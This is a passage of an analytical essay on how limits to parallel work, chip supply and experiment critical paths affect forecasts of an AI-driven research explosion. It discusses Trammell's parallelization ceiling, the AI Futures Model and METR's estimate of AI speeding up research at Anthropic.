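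The two programmes contain the same amount of work, but the exponent λ for a 50-fold increase in researchers is about three times larger for the second. λ also changes as the team grows. With 50,000 researchers, the first programme would still take 50 weeks and the second at least five, so λ would be close to zero in both. An exponent that economists measured over one range of team sizes may therefore be wrong for another.

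### Trammell's ceiling on parallel work

*The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, a July 2026 paper by Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, proposes a growth model with a ceiling. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once.

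Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. In the model, useful research effort is limited either by the available research inputs, such as researchers and computing, or by the technology for dividing up and recombining their work, whichever is scarcer. A simplified version replaces N in Jones's formula with the smaller of two quantities:

growth rate of A = α · min(N, P)^λ / A^β.

P is the largest number of researchers who can usefully work at once with current tools. A company with more than P researchers gains nothing by adding more until it improves its tools.

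After full automation, N grows in proportion to A. Suppose P grows in proportion to A^p and limits research whenever p is below 1. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λp − β). The next table uses invented values of 0.6 for λ and 0.3 for β, and assumes A is tripling each year when automation begins.

| How fast P improves | Exponent of A in the growth rate | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as N (p = 1) | 0.30 | The growth rate doubles with each tenfold rise in A, and A becomes infinite after 3 years |
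| More slowly (p = 0.75) | 0.15 | The growth rate doubles with each hundredfold rise in A, and A becomes infinite after 6 years |
| Just fast enough for steady growth (p = 0.5) | 0 | A keeps tripling each year |

Trammell describes three cases. If parallelization technology keeps up with research inputs, the usual prediction of an explosion holds. If it improves somewhat more slowly, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but doesn't keep raising it indefinitely. In practice, physical limits would stop growth before technology became infinite.

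Passing the usual historical test is therefore necessary for an explosion with fixed research inputs, but not sufficient. In Trammell's model, such an explosion is impossible if algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown. If algorithms have improved faster, the result also depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves, which almost nobody has studied. Trammell believes this technology usually kept up in the past, when the number of researchers grew slowly.

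Two things keep the maximum speedup from parallel work low in AI research. One is the serial depth of experiments, which only better technology, such as faster chips, can reduce. The other is coordination, because researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine their findings.

AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people. Each new copy can start with everything the others have learned, and copies can share code and records without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling considerably when AI takes over research, but probably only once. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually train AI researchers to be more varied than any human team.

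Smarter AI researchers could also speed up progress, and the ceiling on numbers does not affect this. One reader who recommended the paper on a forum thought that better memory and richer communication between AI systems would largely solve the coordination problem, leaving the serial depth of experiments as the main limit. The reader also noted that Trammell's argument concerns technological progress. An economy in which robots build more robots could still grow faster and faster for a time without new inventions.

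*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) takes a more extreme view of coordination. It describes insight as serial, so that adding agents would not produce it any sooner, but an AI that thinks 100 times faster than a person could fit a year of insight into a few days. The AutoScientists experiment is some evidence against the claim about adding agents, since a team of nine found a useful change to the attention calculation that a single agent never proposed. The claim about faster thinking is true only of insights that don't depend on new experimental results.

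Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling by giving ever larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, or by testing which past improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun were separable. Wang and colleagues came close to the first test when they compared team sizes and found that teams of 100 did worse than teams of 64. Their result applies to one fairly small model and one shared forum, and a better forum might raise the limit. It also covers only 12 hours of work, while forecasts require an estimate of how many agents could work together on a programme of several months.

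### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, treats programmers, computing and judgment separately. In the model, AI first takes over all coding, then matches the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. After that, it keeps improving without human researchers.

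The model applies a parallelization penalty to coding labour, L, with a default λ of 0.5. A hundred times as many programmers therefore count as programmers who work ten times as fast, which the model calls serial labour. Computing for experiments, C, has an exponent of 0.65. The model combines the two into experiment throughput, X:

X = (a·C^(0.65ρ) + (1 − a)·L^(0.5ρ))^(1/ρ), where ρ = −0.155.

L and C are multiples of their starting values, and a is the weight on computing. Because ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. If L grows without limit and C stays at 1, X approaches a^(1/ρ). With an invented weight of 0.7, the limit is ten.

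| Programmers | Computing for experiments | Experiment throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times as many | Unchanged | 1.7 times |
| 1 million times as many | Unchanged | 4.1 times |
| Unlimited | Unchanged | 10 times |
| Unchanged | 10 times as much | 2.7 times |
| 50 times as many | 10 times as much | 5.1 times |

The limit is very uncertain. The project's 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is 2 to 201 times.

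In the model, research effort equals experiment throughput multiplied by research taste. If researchers get twice as much from each experiment, research effort doubles, with no penalty for parallel work and no need for extra chips. By the model's estimate, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of a median one. The project's forecasters therefore expect any intelligence explosion to come mainly from better taste. More coding labour would matter less and less, because a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold the laboratory back.

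This is an improvement on a single exponent for all research, but none of these formulas includes the length of an experiment. If better taste lets a laboratory skip half of its experiments, the formula counts this as a doubling of speed, even if the skipped experiments would have run alongside others and the critical path stays the same. The omission matters more as progress accelerates, because a week-long experiment hardly affects a forecast in which capabilities double every year but does affect one in which they double every month. It also affects the model's estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay would set progress back by only a few days.

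Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use four separate parameters: diminishing returns to parallel labour, the initial speedup from automation, the returns to research, and the distance to the limits of what software can achieve. Davidson modelled a separate delay, the time developers need to retrain each generation, in the note on retraining.

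### Too few chips or too long a path

Researchers may wait for experiments because they have too few chips or because the work is a long chain of dependent steps. Suppose a programme consists of 1,000 one-day experiments in five rounds of 200, and each round depends on the one before. The programme takes ten days on 100 machines and five days on 200. Adding more machines wouldn't shorten it further, but chips that ran each experiment twice as fast would still halve the time.

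Economic models usually include only one limit on progress, the shortage of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a formula like the one for experiment throughput, with ρ = −0.2. If computing and labour have equal weights, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could speed up progress by a factor of at most 0.5^(−5) = 32 with the present number of chips. Ten times as many chips would raise this limit to 320, but they would not change a limit set by the critical path.

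A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a forum version of the same post, doubted that the formula holds over such a wide range. The commenter argued that if a company's only computer were a person with an abacus, the same reasoning would predict that switching to modern processors could hardly speed up AI research. The commenter also estimated that since AlexNet, computing for experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude, the number of researchers by three or four, and serial labour, after the parallelization penalty, by perhaps two.

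These estimates suggest that historical evidence is weakest for serial speed, the input that automation could change most. Even the figure of two orders of magnitude comes from applying a penalty to the number of researchers. Human thinking has never sped up 100-fold, so nobody has observed how the pace of research changes when researchers think faster but experiments take just as long.

More chips can ease both problems up to a point, because a laboratory can split each training run across more processors or test several possible next steps at once.

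### Evidence from Anthropic in late 2026

Staff from METR, an outside evaluator, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

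METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure comes mainly from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

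METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the total speedup is 1.9 times, AI would account for a speedup of about 1.7 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

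A doubling of research speed is consistent with very different assumptions about parallel work. If AI only adds researchers, Anthropic would need the equivalent of 5.7 times as many researchers to double its speed with λ = 0.4, but 2.7 times as many with λ = 0.7. The same doubling could come from halving the time between experiments, or from better choices that halve the number of rounds. METR measured the combined effect of all of these on the company's models. Its result is good evidence that AI can speed up research at present levels of computing, but it cannot be used to estimate the further gain from running more copies of the same AI. To separate these effects, a laboratory would need to record when each experiment was ready to start, when it started, and which earlier results it depended on.

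Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers also depend on how far one kind of work can substitute for another. In a note from July, METR (2026) considered researchers at Anthropic who spend half their time coding. If they produce eight times as much code and the rest of their work stays the same, a standard economic formula gives an overall gain of √8, or about 2.8 times. This formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. Suppose instead that researchers must finish each piece of code before they do the rest. If coding becomes eight times faster, Amdahl's law then gives an overall speedup of only about 1.8, and the speedup could never exceed two however fast coding became.
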